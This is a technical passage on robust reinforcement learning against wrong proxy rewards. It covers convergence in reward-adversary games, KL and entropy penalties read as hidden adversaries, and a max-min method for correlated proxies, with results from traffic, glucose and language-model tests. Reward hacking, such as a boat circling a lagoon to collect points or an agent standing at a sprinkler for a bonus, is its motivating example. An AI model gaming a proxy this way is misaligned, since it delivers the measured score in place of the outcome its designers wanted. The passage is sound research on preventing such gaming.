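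The procedure needs payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy. It also needs exact feedback about every option, because Step 4 multiplies any error in the observed average by $t$. The version for players who see only sampled payoffs holds the strategies fixed for about $t^4$ rounds to estimate the $t$-th average accurately enough. After $K$ such stages, play has lasted about $K^5$ rounds and the gap is of order $1/K$, so convergence slows to a rate of about $T^{-1/5}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds.

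This result changes little for a designer who only wants a good final policy. The procedure still has to compute a running average in every round, a step that neural networks lack. Cai and colleagues point out that if only the final round matters, one could run any no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and play the average in round $T$. Their result is more useful when the agent has to perform well throughout training, since its guarantee holds in every round.

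### Pulling strategies towards a reference

Regularization makes the last iterate converge without any averaging. It adds a term to each player's payoff that penalizes moving away from a reference strategy, such as equal probabilities. The new game has a single equilibrium, and the pull towards the reference works against the outward drift. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that with a pull of strength $\mu$, each round multiplies the distance from the new equilibrium by at most

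$$1-\eta\big(\mu\alpha-\eta(\mu^2\beta+\gamma)\big),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants of the game. The pull shrinks the distance by an amount proportional to $\eta\mu$, while the finite step size increases it by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. A small enough step therefore guarantees convergence. In the game with A and B, close to equilibrium, an entropy penalty stops the spiral once $\mu$ exceeds about $\eta/8$.

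The new equilibrium differs from the old one, though perhaps only slightly. In the boat race, an entropy penalty of strength 0.1 on both players pulls them towards equal probabilities. The resulting policy circles in about 9% of episodes instead of 14%, and guarantees 0.848 instead of 0.857. The penalty pulls the policy player towards circling half the time, but the policy circles less often than before because the penalty also moves the reward player away from the game score.

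To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game, the designer must choose $\mu$ of order $\varepsilon$. A suitable algorithm then takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ rounds. This is almost as fast as averaging under optimistic updates, but the designer must fix the desired accuracy in advance. Cai and colleagues report that lowering $\mu$ gradually gives a guarantee for every round, at the slower rate of about $T^{-1/4}$.

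### When players see only sampled payoffs

Last-iterate convergence is harder when each player observes only the payoff of the option it chose (bandit feedback). The average iterate can still reach a duality gap of order $T^{-1/2}$, but Fiegel and colleagues prove that the last iterate cannot if neither player sees the other's choices.

Near equilibrium, players produce little of the information their opponents need. Suppose the policy player must identify which of two similar payoff tables is real, and a wrong guess lowers its payoff by about $\varepsilon$. If the reward player mixes exactly as in equilibrium, every policy earns the same under both tables, so the policy player learns nothing. If the reward player is at distance $g$ from equilibrium, each round provides information of order $(g\varepsilon)^2$, so identifying the table takes $T\approx1/(g\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. A reward player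 that may explore freely can keep $g$ large, which gives $\varepsilon\approx T^{-1/2}$. If its own strategy must also converge, $g$ shrinks along with $\varepsilon$, and setting $g=\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon\approx T^{-1/4}$.

Fiegel and colleagues also give two algorithms that achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. One alternates between exploring and playing its best current estimate, but that estimate is an average of policies. The other uses strong regularization and needs no average, but the designer must know the number of rounds in advance. The best possible rate depends on how strictly one measures convergence, and for the expected gap it is $T^{-1/3}$.

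*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the loss disappears if players can see each other's choices. Its algorithm brings the last iterate to $T^{-1/2}$ with high probability. The table below ignores constants, logarithms and the number of options, so it compares only the rates:

| Iterate and feedback | Best rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
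|---|---|---|
| Average, own payoffs only | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Last, own payoffs only, expected gap | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Last, own payoffs only, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| Last, opponent's choices visible | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |

These results are for games with a finite list of options. A policy player has too many deterministic policies to list and would need to use occupancy measures instead. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) comes closer to this setting because it achieves the $T^{-1/4}$ rate when each player chooses a point from a general convex set and the payoff is linear in each choice.

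In adversarial reward training, the designer can show the policy player which reward was used and how each recorded episode scores under every other candidate reward. The slow convergence rates for players who see only their own payoffs therefore matter less here than in games between independent opponents. The policy player still has to estimate how untried policies would behave.

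## Regularization as a hidden reward adversary

So far the reward player has been a second learner, and much of the trouble with the last policy came from the two learners reacting to each other. For some reward classes, the reward player's best choice has a formula, so it doesn't need to be trained. Substituting that formula into the payoff leaves an ordinary training objective with a penalty on the policy. Many reinforcement learning programs already use such a penalty to keep an agent exploring or to keep a language model close to its earlier behavior, so they are already training against an adversary that can change the reward within limits.

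### The reward class behind a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be a reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The regularized agent maximizes

$$J(\pi,r)-\beta\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency of visits to $s$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy in that state.

Now take an agent with no penalty, and let an adversary lower each reward $r(s,a)$ by an amount $\Delta(s,a)$. A negative amount raises the reward. In every state, the changes must satisfy

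$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

Because the logarithm is concave, any policy then satisfies

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\Delta(s,a)}{\beta}-\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\Big)\le\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\beta}\le 0.$$

The adversary's changes therefore lower the policy's expected reward in each state by at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The choice $\Delta(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$ reaches this bound. The regularized return is thus the policy's worst-case return over this reward class, and maximizing it solves the zero-sum game. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the class for KL and for a wider family of divergences.

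For example, suppose a process has one state, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The reference policy chooses evenly, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Return under the original reward | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.31 |
| A with probability 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| A with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle policy maximizes the regularized return. Against it, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.38 and raises B's by 0.62, so both actions earn 0.62 and the policy player gains nothing by switching. Against a policy that always chooses A, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.69.

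The adversary cannot lower the reward for every action in a state, since lowering one requires raising another. No single reward can fall by more than $\beta\ln(1/\pi_0(a\mid s))$, which is about $1.39\beta$ when the reference policy chooses evenly among four actions. A larger $\beta$ lets the adversary choose from a larger set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues show how the adversary lowers some rewards and raises others in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case reward was lower for moving towards it and higher for moving towards the water.

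This class leaves out an important kind of error, in which the game score overvalues everything a boat does in the lagoon. The true reward is then lower for every action there, and the class contains no such reward. In a state with only one action, the penalty is always zero, so the adversary cannot lower the reward at all. It can lower the reward for entering the lagoon, but only by a limited amount, while the boat collects overvalued points on every later step. A penalty on the whole occupancy measure, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_0)$ with $d_0$ the reference policy's occupancy measure, covers such errors better. It replaces the separate conditions with a single one over all state-action pairs, so the adversary can lower every reward in the lagoon if it raises others elsewhere.

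The guarantee holds for every policy, even if training has not found the best one. A designer can therefore estimate the last policy's worst-case return over the reward class by estimating its regularized return, without averaging over training. The previous section used the same penalty to stop the two players from spiralling outward, which distorted the game, but here the penalty defines the reward class.

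### What it means to be optimal for the worst-case reward

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove the duality for any convex penalty $\Omega$ on the occupancy measure. A convex function is the maximum of the linear functions that lie below it:

$$\Omega(d)=\max_x\big(\langle d,x\rangle-\Omega^*(x)\big),\qquad \Omega^*(x)=\max_d\big(\langle d,x\rangle-\Omega(d)\big).$$

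Subtracting $\beta\Omega(d)$ from the return turns the maximum over $x$ into a minimum, and writing $r'=r-\beta x$ makes it a minimum over rewards. A minimax theorem then allows the two players to move in the other order:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\big(\langle d,r\rangle-\beta\,\Omega(d)\big)=\min_{r'}\Big(\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\langle d,r'\rangle+\beta\,\Omega^*\big(\tfrac{r-r'}{\beta}\big)\Big).$$

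The reward player may now choose any reward, but is penalized for moving away from $r$. For the KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues show that penalizing the reward player this way is equivalent to the hard limit given above.

Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward. They call this striking, but it is weak evidence of robustness. When $\Omega^*$ is increasing, as it is for the KL penalty, they show that the adversary's best reward has the form

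$$r'(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for some function $V$ of the state. This is potential-based shaping with potential $-V$ and nothing else, so all policies have the same return and all are optimal. The protection comes from the worst-case guarantee, which differs between policies.

The same duality applies to methods that learn values. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action, and correct estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, which requires consistency between one step and the next. Husain and colleagues show that penalizing violations of this equation, instead of forbidding them, gives the same optimal value as a matching penalty on the policy. An inconsistency in the estimates then acts like a change in the reward.

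### Entropy and divergence

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards randomness by adding $\beta$ times the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ to the reward in each state. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for training neural network policies, uses this objective. With $|A|$ actions and a uniform reference policy, the entropy equals $\ln|A|$ minus the KL divergence. The maximum-entropy and KL-regularized objectives therefore differ by the constant $\beta\ln|A|$ and have the same optimal policy.

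Their reward classes are different. For the entropy bonus, the condition on the adversary is

$$\sum_a e^{\Delta(s,a)/\beta}\le 1,$$

which forces every $\Delta(s,a)$ to be zero or negative. The adversary can only raise rewards. The original reward is not in the class, because leaving it unchanged gives a sum of $|A|$. In the example with A and B, the adversary's reward is 1.31 for both actions, more than the original reward gives for either. A guarantee of 1.31 under such rewards is of little use to a designer who fears that the real reward is lower than the proxy.

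The entropy class also shrinks as $\beta$ grows, which led Eysenbach and Levine to argue in 2021 that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this puzzle by using the KL form, whose class contains the original reward and grows with $\beta$. The two forms differ only by a constant added to every reward, which changes the worst-case return but not the behavior. A penalty also doesn't determine a unique class. Brekelmans and colleagues compare theirs with a smaller class from earlier work that leads to the same objective.

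### An adversary over a reward posterior

A designer with several reward models, or with one model that reports its uncertainty, can let the adversary start from a probability distribution instead of a single reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work this out for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains on a reward fitted to human preferences. For each prompt and response, they treat the reward as random, with distribution $p$. The adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $q$ if it pays for the difference:

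$$\min_q\big(\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\big)=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The best $q$ multiplies the probability of each reward value $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales the result to sum to one. The quantity on the right is the entropic risk measure, which the policy maximizes instead of the reward. A large $\beta$ restricts the adversary here because it penalizes every departure from $p$ more heavily, whereas in the policy penalty it gives the adversary more freedom.

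Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its mean is 0.5. At $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the probability of 0 to 0.73, which lowers the expected reward to 0.27. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.11 gives a robust value of 0.38. At $\beta=0.1$, the adversary makes 0 almost certain, and the robust value is 0.07, nearly all of it from the penalty.

The formula connects three existing rules for combining reward models. The robust value approaches the models' mean score as $\beta$ grows and their lowest score as $\beta$ goes to zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value is exactly $m-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which matches the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this variance penalty for small ensembles, although with five models the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.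 The penalized value can also be far too low. For the reward that is 0 or 1, it is 0.375 at $\beta=1$, close to the exact value, but −0.75 at $\beta=0.1$, even though the reward is never negative.

A more serious limitation is that this adversary treats each response separately. In the game where A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$, with both rewards equally likely, each policy's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At $\beta=0.1$, A and B are therefore each worth 0.07, and so is any mixture of them. The agent has no reason to mix, even though an equal mixture guarantees 1/2. The formula doesn't account for the fact that A and B can't both earn 0. An adversary with the same KL penalty that had to choose one distribution over $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the whole game would account for this, and the equal mixture would be worth 0.5 at every $\beta$.

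Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation from similar ingredients gives $+\beta\ln\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which rates an uncertain reward above its mean, at 0.62 in the example with $\beta=1$. The designer chooses the minus sign out of concern about reward hacking. The designer can also choose $\beta$, which they set to the policy's own penalty weight only for simplicity. Their paper contains no experiments. If every reward model in the ensemble makes the same mistake, $p$ has little spread and the pessimistic formula offers little protection.

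### Proxies with a known correlation

In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed another way to describe a wrong reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, but that the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the reference policy does. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's occupancy measure.

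*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, gives the adversary every reward with correlation $\rho$ and solves for the worst one. First, rescale the proxy and all candidate rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let $g$ be the policy's expected proxy reward on this scale, and measure its distance from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence

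$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{d_0(s,a)}-1.$$

The return under a candidate reward is the average, over the reference policy's visits, of that reward times the ratio $d_\pi/d_0$. This average is an inner product, so the worst case follows from geometry. Split both the ratio and the reward into a constant, a multiple of the proxy and a remainder perpendicular to both:

1. The constants contribute nothing, because the candidate reward has mean 0.
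2. The proxy parts have coefficients $g$ and $\rho$, so they contribute $\rho g$.
3. The remainders have lengths $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The adversary can point its remainder in any direction, so it points it directly against the policy's.

The worst-case return is therefore

$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The reference policy scores 0 on this scale. If the true reward is in the class and the policy stays within the reference policy's support, the expression is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

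A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 2 has a remainder of length 1. At a correlation of 0.4, the bound is $0.4-0.92=-0.52$, so some reward in the class would make the policy worse than the reference. At a correlation of 0.9, it is $0.90-0.44=+0.46$, so every reward in the class favors the new policy. The bound is zero at a correlation of about 0.71. In general, it is positive exactly when $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so for a given correlation its sign depends on how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance.

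ORPO penalizes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with weight $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ on the rescaled proxy. The max-min objective, divided by $\rho$, has weight $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.4, the weight is 0.92 in ORPO and 2.29 in the max-min objective. The max-min objective also subtracts $g^2$ under the square root, so it doesn't penalize the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy.

In the boat race, human play could serve as the reference policy. If no human player circles the lagoon, a policy that does has infinite divergence from the reference, and the method rules it out. But the method would also rule out a better racing line that no human had tried.

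### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five environments, training every policy on the proxy alone:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy counts speed instead of commute time.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out political cost.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy counts the patient's costs instead of health risk.
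- **Tomato:** the agent waters plants in a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model:** a model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a much larger one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The baselines were ORPO and a version of ORPO with a better-trained estimate of the ratio $d_\pi/d_0$. The first table gives the true reward in its original units, where higher is better.

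| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not applicable | 16.32 |

The max-min policy beat the reference policy in every test, while ORPO fell below it in Pandemic. ORPO earned more true reward than the max-min policy in Traffic, Tomato and the language model test, but it had an advantage because its developers used the true reward to choose its settings, which a designer normally cannot do. In the language model test, Liu, Sun and Zheng also averaged five small reward models, which gave the highest proxy reward of the methods compared but a true reward of only 16.12.

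The second table gives the worst-case return over the reward class, on the scale where the reference policy scores 0.

| Environment | Correlation used | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | not applicable | −0.10 |

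Liu, Sun and Zheng emphasize the improvement over ORPO, which is very large in Traffic and Pandemic. But every number in the table is negative, so the method's formula doesn't guarantee that any of these policies is at least as good as the reference policy, which would have scored 0. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from the reference policy and moved to a lower worst-case return. The true rewards still improved, but the improvement bound did not guarantee this.

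Liu, Sun and Zheng obtained better guarantees by also training policies against a smaller class of rewards, namely weighted sums of known features with nonnegative weights. This version has no equally simple formula, but a standard solver finds the adversary's weights. Over the proxy's features, the resulting policies had worst-case returns of +0.20 in Traffic and +0.65 in Pandemic. Over the true reward's features, the guarantee no longer held and these returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17, because training had left out some features that mattered.

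In Traffic and Pandemic, Liu, Sun and Zheng also drew 1,000 random feature weightings at each of several correlation levels. The max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over much of the range of levels. This test measures typical performance within the class, and the method does better on it than one would expect from its worst-case scores.

### Where the guarantee weakens

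The adversary can assign any reward to state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the formal worst case there is infinitely bad. Liu, Sun and Zheng left visits to these pairs out of the worst-case returns and reported their frequency separately. In Traffic, they found no such visits for the max-min policy in 200 sampled episodes, compared with about 4 in 10,000 visits for ORPO. In Tomato, the omission affects the ranking. ORPO with the better estimate had a higher worst-case return than the max-min policy, −1.09 against −1.37, but visited unseen pairs about three times as often. When these visits are counted, the max-min policy has the better worst-case return only if the worst reward on those pairs is below about −13,500 standard deviations.

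The designer also has to guess the correlation $\rho$. When the proxy gain is positive, the bound rises with $\rho$, so a guess that is too low still gives a valid bound, but one that is too high can turn a negative bound positive. The designer can estimate $\rho$ if the true reward is available for some of the reference policy's state-action pairs, but a small sample leaves a wide range. With 100 labels and an estimate of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.79. Over that interval, the bound for the policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2 ranges from −0.23 to +0.17.

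Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. In Tomato, 0.2 scored higher than the chosen 0.4 unless unseen pairs count heavily. The choice of correlation had large effects. Across Traffic, Pandemic, Glucose and Tomato, only 13 of the 36 max-min policies earned more true reward than the reference policy, compared with 15 of 36 for ORPO at matching settings. At 0.1, the Traffic policy scored −1,428, well below the reference policy's −1,004, even though a low guess should have kept the policy near the reference. This looks like a failure to optimize the objective rather than an overly cautious objective.

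Part of the difficulty is estimating $d_\pi/d_0$ when there are too many states to count visits. Both methods train a network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs and read the ratio from its output. An network that has learned nothing outputs a ratio of 1 everywhere and has a loss of $2\ln 2\approx1.39$. In the original ORPO code, the loss in Traffic stayed at about 1.4. A ratio of 1 gives an estimated divergence of 0, so the penalty nearly vanishes, however far the policy has moved. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained the network for much longer in each round and brought the loss below 0.2. This change alone cut ORPO's visits to unseen pairs by half in Traffic and by almost 90% in Tomato. Longer training hardly helped in Pandemic and Glucose, where the network flagged no unseen pairs, possibly because it could not recognize them.

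Language models avoid this problem if each response counts as a single action. The program can compute the probability of a response under both the trained model and the reference model, so it doesn't need a network to estimate the ratio.

### A formula or a game

With a formula, the policy is trained on a fixed objective instead of against a changing opponent, and the designer can evaluate any single policy without keeping a mixture of policies. The formula also identifies the worst reward, which can help the designer find a flaw in the proxy. In Traffic, for example, the worst reward for the max-min policy puts nearly all its weight on the distance between cars.

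In exchange, the designer has much less choice over which rewards to guard against. A game can use any list of candidates plausible to the designer, but the formulas above need a class with a convenient shape, such as all rewards with a given correlation, and most of these rewards may be ones nobody would propose. If the candidates are neural networks, there is generally no formula for the worst one, and Liu, Sun and Zheng expect that the policy and the adversary would again have to train in turns.

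Using a formula for the penalty does not always remove the second network. In the continuous environments, the ratio estimator has to track the policy as it changes, as a reward player would. If the estimator lags, it understates the penalty and makes the policy look more robust than it is, as a weak adversary would.

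## What survives when policies and values are approximated

The central inequality requires only that the policy player has low regret, however it learns. In a small, known process, the player can plan exactly for each reward. A realistic agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, has too many states to list, and estimates the values of its actions from experience. It can still have low regret, but the proofs of this depend on assumptions about the environment and how the reward player picks rewards.

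### One learner in every state

In 2009, Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues and Jia Yuan Yu and colleagues introduced the adversarial Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities never change, though the agent may not know them, while the reward function can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Most papers use episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. Let $\pi_k$ be the agent's policy in episode $k$, and $V_k^{\pi}$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that episode's reward. The regret over $K$ episodes is

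$$R_K=\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_k^{\pi}-V_k^{\pi_k}\big).$$

This is the policy player's regret from the central inequality, with one episode per round.

Running Hedge over all deterministic policies would take far too many weights. The agent can instead run a separate copy of Hedge in every state, which chooses only among the $A$ actions. The payoff of an action is its action value $Q_k(s,a)$, the expected reward for the rest of the episode if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_k$. The performance difference lemma connects these small problems to the large one. For any fixed policy $\pi^*$,

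$$V_k^{\pi^*}-V_k^{\pi_k}=\sum_s q^*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_k(s,a),$$

where $q^*(s)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ visits $s$ during an episode. States include the step number, so an episode visits each state at most once.

The proof of the lemma starts with an agent that follows $\pi_k$ throughout, then lets $\pi^*$ choose the first action, then the first two, and so on until it chooses all $H$. Each change replaces one action in a state that $\pi^*$ has reached, and $\pi_k$ chooses every later action. The expected gain from each change is therefore the difference in action value at that state, and the $H$ gains add up to the right side of the lemma.

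The weights $q^*(s)$ are the same in every episode because neither $\pi^*$ nor the transitions change. The agent's total regret is therefore a weighted sum of the regrets in the individual states. Each copy of Hedge has payoffs between 0 and $H$, so its regret is at most $H\sqrt{(K/2)\ln A}$. The weights sum to $H$, which gives

$$R_K\le H^2\sqrt{(K/2)\ln A}.$$

With 10 steps, 4 actions and a million episodes, the regret bound is 0.083 per episode, on returns of up to 10. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, although the program has to update every state, including those the agent did not visit. Jonckheere and colleagues show that any no-regret algorithm can replace Hedge in this argument.

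If the adversary could also change the transitions, $q^*$ would differ between episodes and the regrets in the individual states would no longer add up to the total. A different proof would not fully solve this problem, because low regret is computationally hard to achieve in this setting even with full information, according to a 2013 result by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cited in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026).

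### Exploration bonuses

An agent that doesn't know the transitions has to estimate $Q_k$ from past episodes. The lemma weights estimation errors by $q^*$, so they matter most in states that the best policy would visit, and the agent may hardly have seen those states. If the agent underestimates an action there, it may never try that action again. Algorithms therefore add an exploration bonus to each estimate, large enough to cover its plausible error.

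Let $\hat V_k$ denote estimated returns that include these bonuses. Cassel and Rosenberg (2024), in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization*, explain the role of the bonuses by splitting the regret of one episode into three parts:

$$V_k^{\pi^*}-V_k^{\pi_k}=\big(V_k^{\pi^*}-\hat V_k^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V_k^{\pi^*}-\hat V_k^{\pi_k}\big)+\big(\hat V_k^{\pi_k}-V_k^{\pi_k}\big).$$

If the bonuses are large enough, the estimates never understate a return, so the first part is at most zero. Hedge controls the second part. The third part is how much the agent overestimates its own policy's return, which is of the same order as the bonuses along the agent's path. The bonuses thus replace errors on the best policy's path with errors on the agent's path, where each visit adds data. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the bonuses collected there over $K$ episodes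 add up to at most order $\sqrt K$.

*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the best bound for tabular MDPs. With $S$ states and each reward function fully revealed after its episode, the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of the lower bound. The method uses a second kind of bonus to control a term in Hedge's own regret that grows with the variance of the action values in the states the best policy visits. With a bonus equal to this variance, the term depends instead on the states the agent visits, where it is smaller.

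If we ignore constants and logarithms, a problem with 10 steps per episode, 1,000 states and 4 actions requires about 4 million episodes to bring the average regret down to 1, a tenth of the maximum return. With a million states, it would require about 4 billion episodes.

### Linear Markov decision processes

In a large state space, the agent has to generalize from states it has visited to states it hasn't. The standard model for studying this is the linear Markov decision process, in which each state-action pair has a known list $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features, and

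$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi(s')\rangle,\qquad r_k(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_k\rangle.$$

The agent does not know $\psi$. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected value $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ is linear in $\phi(s,a)$. Every policy's action values are therefore linear too, and the agent can estimate their $d$ coefficients by regression on past transitions. The exploration bonus becomes a multiple of

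$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\text{past visits}}\phi\,\phi^\top,$$

which is large when the features point in a direction that the data barely cover.

The regression works because the function class is Bellman complete. This means that if any function in the class is used as the values at the next step, the correct action values one step earlier are also in the class. This is a stronger requirement than containing the true values. Without it, the regression can have an error that no amount of data removes, and the agent passes this error back to earlier steps. Enlarging the class can break completeness, because the action values computed from each added function must also be in the class.

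Even with linear features, proving a regret of order $\sqrt K$ was difficult. Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this to the number of policies the agent might produce. The regression targets are the agent's own value estimates, which depend on the same data, so the error bound has to hold for every value function that could arise. The bound weakens as the variety of possible value functions grows.

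Hedge's policy depends on the sum of all past action-value estimates. If each estimate is linear, the sum is too, so $d$ numbers describe the policy however long training lasts. But estimates in unexplored regions can be far too large, so algorithms usually clip them to the range of possible values. A sum of clipped functions has no such short description, and the variety of possible policies grows with $K$.

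Han Zhong and Tong Zhang limited the growth in 2023 by updating the policy only between batches of episodes, which gave regret of order $K^{3/4}$. Sherman and colleagues reduced the regret to order $\sqrt K$ by first exploring without regard to reward, until clipping was unnecessary almost everywhere the agent could go. Cassel and Rosenberg removed this initial exploration. They keep the estimates bounded by multiplying the features by a factor between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 where the agent is uncertain. Their regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4d^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

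### Full feedback and bandit feedback

These three results for linear processes assume full feedback, so the agent sees the whole reward function after each episode. With bandit feedback, it sees only the rewards it received. Haipeng Luo and colleagues proved the first bound for linear processes with bandit feedback and no simulator in 2021, and Yan Dai's and Uri Sherman's groups improved it in 2023. Later that year, *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order $K^{3/4}$ and an inefficient one with regret of order $\sqrt K$. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) achieved $\sqrt K$ in polynomial time.

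The last column of the table ignores constants, which can be enormous, so it compares only the rates.

| Efficient algorithm, bandit feedback | Regret | Episodes for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2021 | $K^{14/15}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | $K^{8/9}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Sherman and colleagues, 2023 | $K^{6/7}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert | $K^{3/4}$ | 10,000 |
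| Liu, Wei and Zhou | $K^{1/2}$ | 100 |

Both $\sqrt K$ algorithms summarize a policy by its expected features at each step. The return is linear in this summary, so the problem becomes choosing a point from the set of achievable summaries. But this set depends on the unknown transitions. The 2023 algorithm estimates a summary for every policy in an exponentially long list. The 2026 algorithm keeps a region that contains the achievable set and picks target points inside it. For each target, it either finds a list of policies whose average summary is close to the target, or cuts away part of the region that contains the target but no achievable point. As in Abbeel and Ng's projection method, the agent then plays a mixture of the policies found.

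The 2026 algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode, but robust training usually provides more information, because the designer runs the reward player and can give the policy player the entire reward function. The bandit bound, of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$, has much larger factors of $d$ and $H$ than Cassel and Rosenberg's bound for full feedback. With 10 features and 10 steps, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, the bandit bound becomes informative only after about $10^{17}$ episodes, compared with about 100,000 for the full-feedback bound.

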